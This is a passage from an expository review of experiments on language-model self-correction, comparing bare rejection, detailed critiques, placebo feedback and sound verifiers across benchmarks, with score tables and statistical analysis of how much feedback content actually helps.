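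The improvement may come from the new instruction, from having an earlier reply to reconsider, or from both. Okumura proposes, but did not run, a control that puts the request for advice and the instruction to reconsider into a single prompt in a new session. If the models did equally well there, the earlier reply would have contributed nothing. Another of his conditions suggests that they might do equally well. When the first prompt requested an academic examination of causal relationships, 91.7% to 100% of first replies were suitably cautious. However, that prompt did not include a request for business advice, as the proposed control would.

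Conversation history can also make self-correction look worse, if a model is less likely to criticise what it has just written. In the bias test described earlier, feedback from a separate copy of the model worked better. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models more often flag a wrong claim when the same text appears to come from someone else. Telling models to distrust themselves helped less. The paper's test had only 30 tasks per setting and used only tasks where an ordinary request to check had failed, so the size of the effect will not carry over to ordinary use. An experimenter who finds no correction within one conversation should try the same review in a fresh session, with the answer attributed to another writer.

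### Do the 2023 results hold for reasoning models?

The finding that self-correction lowers accuracy no longer holds for every model. Liu and Meng tested several newer models on two mathematics benchmarks and StrategyQA. Repeated self-correction raised the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, by 3.4 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points and o4-mini stayed level, but GPT-5 lost accuracy, so training a model to reason does not always prevent a loss.

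*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* is more favourable, with significant gains on every benchmark when it pools its five models. These are the scores of four of them before and after correction:

| | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
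| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini Pro (two versions) | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

In the SAT problems, a model must find true or false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula, and it can check a solution by substituting the values. Claude Haiku corrected about 73% of its wrong answers there without changing any right answer to a wrong one. On the multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, it changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 20% of its wrong answers. This fits the 2023 pattern, in which models did worst on tasks that always offered another option.

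The gains on HLE, a set of expert-level questions, are less impressive than they look. Haiku switched away from 77% of its right answers there and still gained 2.5 points, because it had so few right answers to begin with. Guessing among five options would score 20%, so a model that starts at 11% can improve by switching answers at random.

Gemini Pro, the strongest model, gained at most three points on any of these benchmarks. The paper suggests that such models may already correct themselves while reasoning towards their first answer, which would leave fewer errors for a separate review to fix. It did not compare revision with voting over newly sampled answers.

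Recent models still have difficulty judging their own answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that when a model decides which of its answers to revise, repeated rounds break more answers than they fix. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each of 86 AIME problems and then chose one for each problem. At least one solution was correct for 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a correct one for only 41.9%.

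## Feedback with more or less information

A message that points out an error also gives the model some things that don't depend on what the message says. The model gets another attempt, learns that its answer was wrong, and can usually see the failed answer in the conversation. Any of these could raise the score by itself. To find out what the content adds, an experimenter can start with a plain second attempt and add one kind of information at a time. For Christina's party, where the model first answered $18, the conditions would be:

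| Condition | What the model reads before its next attempt | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Independent resampling | The original question only | Another attempt |
| Bare rejection | The question, the $18 answer and "This is wrong" | The verdict and a record of the failed answer |
| First error | The same, plus "You deducted the absent friends twice" | One fault |
| All errors | The same, plus any further faults (here there are none) | The other faults |
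| Full solution | The same, plus "16 × 0.75 = 12 bags, and 12 × $2 = $24" | The method and the answer |

The content effect of each addition is the difference in score between its row and the row above. This comparison requires the same number of attempts, temperature and stop rule in every condition. If a sound verifier or an answer key ends the loop, revision cannot lower any score, but neighbouring conditions share that advantage.

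### Colouring graphs with GPT-4

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested most of these conditions in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*. GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network, using a limited number of colours, so that no two connected points matched. The test used 100 networks of 10 to 17 points, with an average of 24 connections. The sound verifier was a program that checked each connection for matching colours.

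GPT-4 solved 16% of the puzzles in one attempt. When it checked its own colourings and revised them up to 15 times, it solved only 1%. When the program checked them instead, it solved nearly 40%. It made no significant difference whether the program reported only that the colouring was wrong, identified the first clash or listed them all.

The researchers then re-examined the self-critique runs. GPT-4 had produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the 100 networks, but it approved none of them. In 39 cases it reported clashes that did not exist. The other correct colouring came in the last round and became the final answer because no rounds were left. If a sound verifier had decided when to stop and GPT-4 had still written its mostly false critiques, the score would have been about 40%. It could have been up to four points higher, because GPT-4 ended four of the loops early on wrong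 colourings. When GPT-4 instead produced fifteen independent samples and the program picked out any correct one, the score was also 40%.

GPT-4 did act on the feedback. In 94% of cases where a message named one clash, GPT-4 recoloured the two points so that they no longer matched. It also recoloured the points in 94% of cases where the researchers falsely reported a clash between two points that already had different colours. Correct messages probably did little to improve the score because removing one clash can easily create another, and a list of clashes doesn't show which colouring would avoid them all.

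### Three more puzzles

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the experiment to other puzzles, with 100 problems of each kind. In Game of 24, the model uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. In Blocksworld, it plans moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is a disguised version in which the moves have names such as "feast" and "succumb".

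| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Majority vote over 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |
| 15 samples, sound verifier | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| 25 samples, sound verifier | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Bare rejection, sound verifier | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| First error, sound verifier | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
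| All errors, sound verifier | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |

Voting added almost nothing, although it used as many answers as the 15-sample condition with a verifier. It was a weak baseline for some of these puzzles because correct answers can differ and split the vote. Swapping the colours in a correct three-colour solution, for instance, gives six equally correct versions.

The failures of self-critique follow from GPT-4's errors as a verifier. Stechly and colleagues measured these on a mixture of correct, altered, random and model-written solutions:

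| | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every right answer and replaced it. In Game of 24, the problem was accepting wrong answers. GPT-4 had a 10.4% chance of accepting a wrong answer, and if that chance is the same in every round, the chance of accepting at least one of 15 wrong answers in a row is 81%.

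Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict on Game of 24 cut false acceptances to 0.2% and false rejections to 4.3%. Self-critique then solved 32% of the problems, up from 3%. Intrinsic self-correction succeeded here, doing far better than a majority vote over 15 answers. But checking this way took 17 times as many output tokens, and the prompt for the first answer told the model to answer immediately, without any reasoning. The change did not fix self-critique on the other puzzles, where it scored 0% on graph colouring, 53% on Blocksworld and 5% on Mystery Blocksworld.

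### Did the content matter?

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the information in the critiques mattered less than earlier work had claimed. They write that the three levels of feedback made very little difference. This is true of three of the puzzles but not of Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. Fifteen samples reached 68% on Blocksworld, and 25 reached only 72%.

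Blocksworld feedback is unusually easy to use. A typical message is that the model cannot pick up the red block at step 7 because another block is on top of it. The model can keep the first six steps and clear the red block before going on. In Game of 24, the equivalent message is that an expression comes to 15 instead of 24, which gives the model little idea of what to try next.

Feedback in Mystery Blocksworld has the same form as in Blocksworld, but the names are disguised. For example, the action "succumb object a" fails because a condition called "pain object" does not hold. GPT-4 scored 8% with first-error feedback and 10% when told only that its answer was wrong. It apparently could not use the extra information once the words had lost their usual meaning.

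GPT-4's critiques of its own Blocksworld plans were poor. In a separate test, it rejected 25 of 40 of its own plans that included an impossible move, but did not correctly explain the fault in any of them. Self-critique still raised its score from 40% to 55%, close to the 60% it reached when a sound verifier rejected wrong plans without explanation. Most of that gain probably came from the verdicts, since the explanations were usually wrong. Accurate explanations added another 27 points.

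### What a test of 100 problems can show

Small differences between the other scores are hard to interpret. If a method solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 38% on 100 problems, this is 4.9 points. The standard error of a difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. About 95% of the time, the true difference lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one. For the step from bare rejection to first error, this gives:

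| | Measured content effect | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | +2 points | −11 to +15 |
| Graph colouring | −1 point | −14 to +12 |
| Blocksworld | +27 points | +15 to +39 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | −2 points | −10 to +6 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the Blocksworld result. In the other rows, the data are consistent with no effect, but also with a useful gain of five points. When scores are near 38%, an experiment would need about 1,500 problems in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect.

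These ranges are probably too wide, because every condition used the same problems. If only 15 graphs changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse, the graph colouring range would shrink to about −9 to +7, but the published totals don't show how many changed.

The same caution applies to the Blocksworld results of 60% with bare rejection and 68% with 15 samples. They differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, which is weak evidence that seeing failed plans made GPT-4 worse. First-error feedback scored 19 points higher than 15 samples, a difference of about 3.3 standard errors.

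Temperature also differed between some of the conditions. In the 2023 graph colouring study, the feedback loops ran at a temperature of 0 and the 15 samples at 1. The 2024 paper gives a temperature of 1 for sampling but none for the feedback loops. Unlike resampling, a feedback loop can run at 0 because the growing conversation changes the prompt, but its answers may still vary less. The tie at about 40% could therefore reflect a benefit from feedback offset by less varied answers. Comparisons between bare rejection and first-error feedback are safer if both loops used the same temperature.

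### What bare rejection adds

For GPT-4 on these puzzles, bare rejection did about as well as resampling, but newer models can gain much more from it. *Seq@K* (2026) compares five attempts in sequence, each after a bare rejection, with five independent attempts. On two sets of programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher with sequential attempts than with independent ones. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the difference was at most 3.3 points.

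*Seq@K* attributes Sonnet's gain to the model's ability to diagnose the failed code on its own. This fits the lack of a similar gain on DKR, a benchmark that grades answers against a rubric. Telling models only that their answer had been rejected added about one point there, on average across six models. Critiques written without the rubric fixed about as many faults as independent retries did. Critiques written with the rubric fixed many more, and feedback on RefineBench also helped much more when it drew on the marking scheme.

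Showing a model its failed answers could help it avoid repeating them, or it could lead the model to make the same mistake again. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a critique from a larger model raised pass@4 from 0% to 27.6%. Adding other failed attempts to the critique raised it to 30.4%, but the average accuracy of the answers rose by only about half a point. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that programming models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters scored six to seven points lower when they saw their failed program without useful feedback than when they started over.

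### Naming the suspected line

Programming experiments can also test feedback that locates the cause of a failure as well as reporting it. In *FLARE* (unrelated to the search method of the same name mentioned earlier), Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict which line of a program contains the bug. The programming model received the public test results and the suspected line, then rewrote the program, for up to five rounds. Hidden tests determined the final score.

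The researchers also ran the loop without the suspected line. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries:

| | LiveCodeBench (175 tasks) | BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 44.0% | 36.2% |
| Test results, one revision per round | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| Test results and suspected line, one revision per round | 54.9% | 58.5% |
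| Ten fresh programs, best on public tests | 63.4% | 62.0% |
| Test results, ten revisions per round | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| Test results and suspected line, ten revisions per round | 65.1% | 69.7% |

With one revision per round, including the suspected line in the feedback raised the score by 4.6 points on LiveCodeBench and 4.7 on BigCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench gain is eight tasks, or less than one standard error, while the BigCodeBench gain is 54 tasks, or about 2.3 standard errors. Only BigCodeBench, the larger benchmark, gives good evidence that the effect is real.

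With ten revisions per round, naming a suspected line added 6.9 and 10.2 points. Part of this gain may come from variety, because each of the ten prompts named a different line, which would push the model towards ten different revisions even if most of those lines were correct. In a separate check on 100 failed programs, the predictor's first choice was the faulty line 67% of the time. Naming lines at random would show how much of the gain depends on finding the faulty one.

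The ten fresh programs are also a demanding baseline, since they beat the loop with test results alone on both benchmarks, even though that loop could write ten revisions in each of five rounds. The differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that GPT-4o-mini gained more from reading test results than from starting again. When the loop also received the suspected line, it clearly beat fresh programs on BigCodeBench and roughly matched them on LiveCodeBench. The results were more favourable to feedback for the four other models Yao and colleagues tested. On BigCodeBench, all four scored higher with one revision per round, guided by test results and the suspected line, than with ten fresh programs.

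People's comments can also tell a model where to look for faults. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised flawed replies with and without a user's feedback. In real conversations, a large model fixed the problem the user had raised 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. The larger model could find more of the faults by itself, so the feedback added less. The scoring also favours feedback, because the judge checked every revision against the user's complaint, which the model was shown in only one condition.

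### From hints to a worked solution

Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, varied the amount of information in finer steps. Nine models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. For each question a model got wrong, it received the correct answer and wrote several kinds of reflection, from general advice to a worked solution. A program then removed the answer from these reflections, and the model tried the question again with one kind at a time. In the simplest condition, the model was told only that it had been wrong.

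| | First answer | Told it was wrong | General advice | Explanation of the error | Worked solution | All notes, answer left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.6% | 82.7% | 84.0% | 87.6% | 92.5% | 97.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.2% | 84.9% | 85.2% | 90.8% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.1% | 81.3% | 82.4% | 81.2% | 81.8% | 97.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.6% | 48.1% | 59.1% | 65.5% | 60.0% | 83.7% |

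Renze and Guven report that every kind of reflection improved accuracy significantly, but the models retried only their wrong answers, so random guessing would also have improved it significantly. GPT-4 got 214 questions wrong and fixed 41 of them, or 19%, after learning only that it had been wrong. Guessing at random among the untried options would fix 33% of wrong answers on four-option questions and 25% on five-option questions.

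Renze and Guven suggest that the model may have worked more carefully on its second attempt or picked its second choice. They did not test a condition in which the model tried again without feedback that its first answer was wrong. At their temperature of 0, such a retry would probably have repeated the first answer in most cases, so a useful comparison would have needed a higher temperature in both conditions.

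Comparing the kinds of reflection is more informative, because all of them had the same advantage from the answer key. GPT-4 scored 9.8 points higher with a worked solution than when it was told only that its answer was wrong, and its repair rate rose from 19% to 65%. But the solution could give away much of the answer. In the sample reflection in the prompt, the model has to multiply the number of letters in "Ames" by the number in "Iowa". A solution like this would still contain 4 × 4 after the program removed the answer, 16. Renze and Guven acknowledge this kind of indirect leak.

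Gemini 1.5 Pro is a surprising exception. It scored only half a point higher with its worked solutions than when told only that its answer was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 questions. The program often removed more text than necessary, which may have damaged Gemini's notes more than the other models', although all the notes went through the same process.

### Near-complete feedback

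In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave models up to ten chances to correct each wrong answer. They compared telling the model only that its answer was wrong with giving it feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the correct answer and, for some benchmarks, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the feedback, but left the intermediate steps.

Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, reached 73.3% on the 2024 AIME problems with the detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than with bare rejection. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, 10.6 points more. Two other Llama models gained 26.7 and 33.3 points on AIME, and 6.6 and 13.1 on GPQA. Maverick's AIME gain amounts to eight of the 30 problems, or about 2.2 standard errors. The other two models gained at least as much on AIME, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though all three worked on the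 same problems.

The models also made poor use of bare rejections on GPQA. After ten rounds, Maverick had solved about 86% of the questions, though trying the other three options in turn would have solved them all. Jiang and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions the models often returned to the same one or two options, even after repeated rejections. Some of the measured benefit of detailed feedback may therefore come from keeping the model from repeating a rejected answer.

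Even with detailed feedback, models improved less than they could have. Jiang and colleagues estimated how accurate a model would be if it fully used all the feedback it received. On AIME, the best models were still 15–25% below that level after ten rounds. On a task that required multiplying numbers as if they were written in base 16, no model passed 20%. When they examined the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong with extended reasoning, they attributed most of the errors to the model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback.

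The Llama models ran at a temperature of 0, which encourages repetition. Raising the temperature each round improved the results, and so did rejecting answers the model had already tried, although neither change gave the model more information about its mistake. Accuracy remained below the estimated ideal.

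## Feedback with its content removed or shuffled

A detailed critique differs from "This is wrong" in length, tone and layout, and any of these differences might change what a model does next. A long message, even if it contains nothing relevant to the problem, may prompt a longer reply with more room for reasoning, or push the model further from its first answer. Placebo feedback helps separate these effects from the effect of the content. It keeps the form of a real critique, but the experimenter removes, shuffles or replaces the relevant part.

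### Four placebos for the gift-bag problem

Suppose the real critique of the $18 answer is "In step 2 you deducted the absent friends again. The 0.75 already allows for them." An experimenter could replace it with any of these:

| Placebo | What the model reads | What it shares with the real critique | What it may still convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty message | "No feedback." | A second attempt and a request to revise | A hint that something is wrong |
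| Generic advice | "Reread the question and check each step." | The same, plus an instruction to look for faults | A method that works |
| Critique of another problem | "You priced 30 yogurts, but Terry eats two a day." | Length, tone and level of detail | Common types of error, and false directions |
| Stripped critique | "In step 2 you ___ again. The ___ already ___." | Layout and some of the wording | The place and type of the fault |

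Even an empty message may not be neutral, because a request to revise can itself suggest an error. If the experimenter sends messages only after wrong answers, an empty one is equivalent to saying the answer is wrong. Generic advice can also help the model. The model got Christina's problem wrong because it misread the question, so "reread the question" might have been enough to correct it.

A critique of another problem is realistic, but a model that believes it may abandon a correct step. The critique can also be right by accident. If a set of yes/no questions is evenly split, a shuffled critique that argues for "yes" is right about half the time. A random shuffle also returns an average of one critique to its original problem, regardless of the number of problems, which matters with ten problems but hardly at all with 1,000. A derangement, a shuffle that moves every item, prevents these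 returns.

Critiques with their content removed are the hardest to write. If the experimenter removes too little, the word "again" in the table may be enough for the model to correct its answer. Removing too much can take away part of the task, and the model then fails for reasons unrelated to feedback.

Because placebos can help or harm, an experiment also needs a condition without feedback. The total effect of a critique then splits into two parts:

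real − none = (placebo − none) + (real − placebo).

The effect of feedback's form is the score with placebo feedback minus the score with no feedback, and the effect of its content is the score with real critiques minus the score with the placebo. Suppose a model scores 60% without feedback, 68% with a placebo and 69% with real critiques. Real critiques raise the score by nine points, but only one of those points comes from their content. Now suppose the placebo misleads the model, which scores 51% with it and 61% with real critiques. The content effect is then ten points, but a user who switched from no feedback to real critiques would gain only one.

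### Specific and generic advice in Self-Refine

In an early test of this kind, Madaan and colleagues' *Self-Refine* compared the usual specific critiques on three tasks with generic critiques and with revision without feedback. A generic critique might ask for more efficient code, while a specific one would point to a repeated calculation inside a loop.

| Score by type of feedback | Specific | Generic | None |
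|---|---|---|---|
| Making programs faster (ChatGPT) | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review (ChatGPT) | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms (GPT-3.5) | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that specific, actionable feedback works best, and it scored highest on every task. But generic feedback achieved much of the same improvement over no feedback: 44% of it on programs, 71% on acronyms and 72% on reviews.

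The score of zero on the review task probably comes more from the mild examples in the task's first prompt than from the model's need for criticism. Without feedback, the model may never have learned how far to change the sentiment.

### Shuffled advice about lies

Clearer evidence that the content of feedback matters comes from a study of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and often lie. In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 read 102 conversations from one game, along with the state of the board and the players' orders, and list which of the 915 messages it judged to be lies. GPT-4 then criticised each list without access to the correct answers, and the list was revised by GPT-4 using that criticism.

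In one conversation, France lied to England, saying that Germany had offered to move a fleet to the North Sea. GPT-3 missed this lie but flagged a later message as a lie. GPT-4 wrote in its feedback that Germany had ordered its fleet to Belgium, so France might have invented the offer.

The main score, lying-F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged messages that were lies and the share of lies that the model flagged. According to the percentages that Banerjee and colleagues report, GPT-4 scored about 0.22 on its own and 0.30 after revising GPT-3's answers with GPT-4's feedback. Random guessing scored 0.093.

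They then tried two placebos. In one, GPT-4 received the text "No feedback." before revising. The score was well below the one with real feedback and close to GPT-3's original score. The paper describes the remaining improvement as slight in one place and as not significant in another. In the other placebo, they shuffled GPT-4's critiques among the conversations, which also lowered the score significantly. They conclude that most of the gain comes from the content of the feedback.

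The shuffled critiques probably did some harm themselves. Feedback in this task refers to messages by number, so advice about message 6 in one conversation points to an arbitrary message in another, or to one that does not exist. The revision prompt explicitly allowed GPT-4 to reject the feedback, but the model still did worse. The empty message is therefore the safer comparison. It is much shorter than a real critique, but length seems to have mattered little, because the correlation between feedback length and the score afterwards was below 0.25 for every human and model that wrote feedback.

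Removing the critique also removed some computation. GPT-4 analysed the messages again as it wrote about 280 tokens of feedback per conversation, and neither placebo included a fresh analysis of the same conversation. A model's feedback to itself is partly more reasoning about the problem, so GPT-4 might have done as well by writing a second analysis without calling it feedback. A fairer control would give it the same number of tokens to think about the conversation before revising the list.

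### Random words that worked

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, found that a placebo outperformed most of the real feedback. Their method, iFlip, asks a language model to make the smallest edit to a text that changes the label a classifier gives it, for example from positive to negative for a film review. If the label has not changed, the model receives feedback and tries again, for up to five rounds.

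The real feedback was either the classifier's confidence in its label, a list of the words that contributed most to the label, as estimated by methods such as SHAP, or a critique written by the language model itself. For placebos, Wang and colleagues listed randomly chosen words as if they were important, or listed the least important ones. These are the shares of texts whose label changed when OLMo2-7B, a small open model, edited them. SNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

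| Feedback | IMDb film reviews | AG News articles | SNLI, editing the premise | SNLI, editing the hypothesis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% | 74.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| Least important words (SHAP) | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.2% | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| Most important words (SHAP) | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% | 77.9% |
| Classifier's confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% | 80.9% |
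| Written critique | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Confidence, SHAP and critique together | 98.5% | 74.5% | 64.0% | 77.5% | 78.6% |

Random words beat no feedback on three of the four tasks, including by 16.4 points on SNLI premises, where they also beat every kind of real feedback. On average, they did better than the combined version of the full method, and only the classifier's confidence beat them, by less than a point. Wang and colleagues describe the gains from random feedback as modest and conclude that feedback generally improves the results. Their figures support only the narrower conclusion that putting something in the feedback slot helped this model, and that accurate word lists helped no more than random ones.

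They also report that pointing to the most important words consistently worked better than pointing to the least important. But the advantage averages less than one percentage point across four ways of estimating importance, and with one of them, SHAP, pointing to the least important words worked slightly better.

All eight rates for random words and for no feedback are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests that each task used 500 texts. With that many texts, a difference of less than about five points could easily be chance. The 16.4-point gain is far outside that range, while the 1.4-point loss on SNLI hypotheses is well within it.

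Random words may have helped by making the attempts more varied. The loop stops at the first edit that changes the label, so a model needs only one success, and a list of words gives it a new place to start. Larger edits don't seem to explain the advantage over real word lists. On SNLI premises, texts edited with random words stayed slightly closer in meaning to the originals than those edited with SHAP's words (similarity scores of 0.865 and 0.847). The real lists may also have been poor guides on SNLI, where the importance estimates reflected the classifier's reasoning much less faithfully than on the other tasks. The models also often ignored the lists and rephrased whole sentences.

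### A preregistered test on small models

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) has the most thorough placebo design. İşcan fixed the conditions and the rule for interpreting them before the main run. He tested small programming models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 40 Python problems that earlier attempts had failed to solve. In each condition the model wrote four programs per problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of them passed the public tests.

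A controller trained on records of earlier errors chose how to describe a failure in the prompt and which kind of repair to request. One placebo kept the prompt's task, function name and layout but replaced the facts about the error with irrelevant text. Another used error facts from a different problem.

| What the prompt contained | Problems solved, of 40 | Tests passed by the best program, on average |
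|---|---|---|
| Real error content | 10 | 45.1% |
| The same layout with the error facts removed | 12 | 42.7% |
| Error facts from another problem | 8 | 37.7% |
| Baseline | 7 | 38.6% |

İşcan interprets these results with a two-gate rule. In this experiment, real content had to beat the baseline by at least three problems to pass the signal gate, and every placebo by at least five to pass the content gate. If it passes only the signal gate, İşcan attributes the improvement to form. Real content beat the baseline by exactly three problems, but it trailed the stripped placebo by two and led the mismatched one by only two, so it failed the content gate and İşcan recorded a null result.

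An earlier trial in the same research programme shows why the content gate matters. Self-repair with real feedback solved six more of the 69 problems than the baseline, a promising result (p = 0.073), but only one more than the placebo.

To test whether chance could explain a lead, İşcan used an exact McNemar test, which ignores problems that both conditions solved or both failed. If d problems remain and the real content won b of them, the one-sided p-value is the probability of at least b heads in d tosses of a fair coin. Against error facts from another problem, real content won four and lost two, so

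p = (15 + 6 + 1)/64 = 0.34.

The p-value for a lead of five problems depends on the split. It is 0.03 for five to none and 0.09 for seven to two. İşcan therefore based the decision on the leads and reported the tests beside them.

### What 40 problems leave open

The model solved two problems only with the real error content and four only with the stripped placebo, a difference of −5 percentage points for real content relative to the placebo. An approximate 95% range for the true difference runs from −17 to +7 points. The data fit a useful gain of five points as well as they fit a large loss, so they do not show that error content is useless.

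To show that two conditions work about equally well, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance, say five points either way, and find that the whole range fits inside it. İşcan ran no such test and says repeatedly that the results are not evidence of equivalence. The stripped placebo was ahead on the count of solved problems, but real content was 2.4 points ahead on the average share of tests passed. That 2.4-point difference could easily be chance too (p = 0.69).

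The programs were run only on public tests, because the plan allowed hidden tests only if real content passed both gates. So nobody knows how many of the 10 and 12 solutions were correct. In an earlier stage with a smaller model, programs passed the public tests on 48 problems and also passed the hidden tests on 35 of those.

The baseline is somewhat unclear. İşcan calls it free of intervention, but the list of prompt conditions describes it as the same controller in its pretrained state, without updates during the run. If the second description is correct, the three-problem lead measures the benefit of those updates, and the experiment has no condition without feedback. The controller also sorted errors into categories before writing the prompt, which, as İşcan acknowledges, may have discarded details from the raw error message.

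In the pilot, the placebo prompt omitted the programming task as well as the error facts, leaving only a generic request and an invented function name. Any real feedback would have outperformed it. İşcan found the mistake before the main run and restored the task. He also withdrew an apparent gain of six points elsewhere in the project because the method under test had sampled 12 programs, while its fixed competitors had sampled only eight. With eight each, the gain fell to 2.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

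One author designed the controller, the placebos and the audits, so an independent replication would be valuable, preferably with several hundred problems.

### Training on shuffled errors

A model might be unable to use error content in a prompt but still learn from it in training. İşcan tested this by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, and evaluating it on the same 40 problems. The 1,964 training examples came from 236 other problems, and each example contained a task, a failed program and facts about the error. For the placebo, he trained another adapter on the same examples, but with the error facts shuffled so that each task came with facts from a different task. He trained both adapters for the same number of steps.

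The model solved eight problems with the real adapter, 10 with the shuffled one and eight with none. Real content again did no better than the shuffled placebo, and this time it did no better than the baseline either. Of the eight problems the model solved with the real adapter, it also solved four without an adapter.

Training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the training text, fell by more than 99% for both adapters. A model can fit mismatched pairs just as well as matched ones by memorising them, so without the shuffled adapter, an experimenter might have mistaken the fall in loss for a sign that the model had learned how errors relate to programs. To check that the adapter was working, İşcan also confirmed that turning it on changed the model's output and turning it off restored the original exactly.

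This comparison isolates the effect of the training data's content, because the prompts were the same in all three conditions. The model wrote its first two programs for each problem without feedback. If both failed, it saw its latest failed program and the real error facts before writing two more. The three conditions together solved 20 problems in the first two attempts and six more in the last two. More attempts without the error facts might also have solved some of those six.

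The null result also has several possible explanations. The 1,964 examples come from only 236 problems, which may be too few for the model to learn anything general about repair. İşcan tested only one model and one adapter size, so the result is weak evidence about training larger models on more varied critiques.

### The text of the failed attempt

Most feedback arrives in a conversation that also contains the failed answer, and a placebo can show the effect of that answer alone. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied agents that call software tools. When a call fails, the agent's program normally adds the call and its error message to the conversation and asks the model to continue. Gumaan measured how likely six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters were to write the same call again.

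His placebo was a neutral message, which acknowledged the call but did not report whether it had worked. Let C be the conversation before the attempt and a the failed call. The change in the log-probability of repeating the call then has two parts:

copying = log P(a | C, a, neutral message) − log P(a | C)

meaning = log P(a | C, a, error message) − log P(a | C, a, neutral message)

If models used error messages as intended, the meaning term would be negative and large enough to outweigh any copying.

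Every model became more likely to repeat the failed call after receiving the error message. The odds of each token in the call rose by a factor of about 2.8. When Gumaan compared four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The meaning term was small. It made repetition slightly more likely on tool calls, perhaps because the error message named the tool and its arguments again, and slightly less likely in a separate test on repairing MBPP programs.

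Gumaan wrote the failed calls himself by altering correct ones, for example by dropping an argument or making a tool's name plural. Every model saw the same mistakes, which allows a fair comparison. But the models would rarely have made these mistakes themselves, and none of the altered calls was a model's most likely call before the failure. When an agent in ordinary use repeats a failed call, it is repeating one it chose itself, so the call's probability starts higher and has less room to rise.

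He therefore also let the agents run freely and tried several remedies. Telling them not to repeat the call did not reduce repetition. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because a model that always picks its most likely reply will give the same reply to the same conversation. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase in the measured probabilities, and the models stopped repeating the call word for word.

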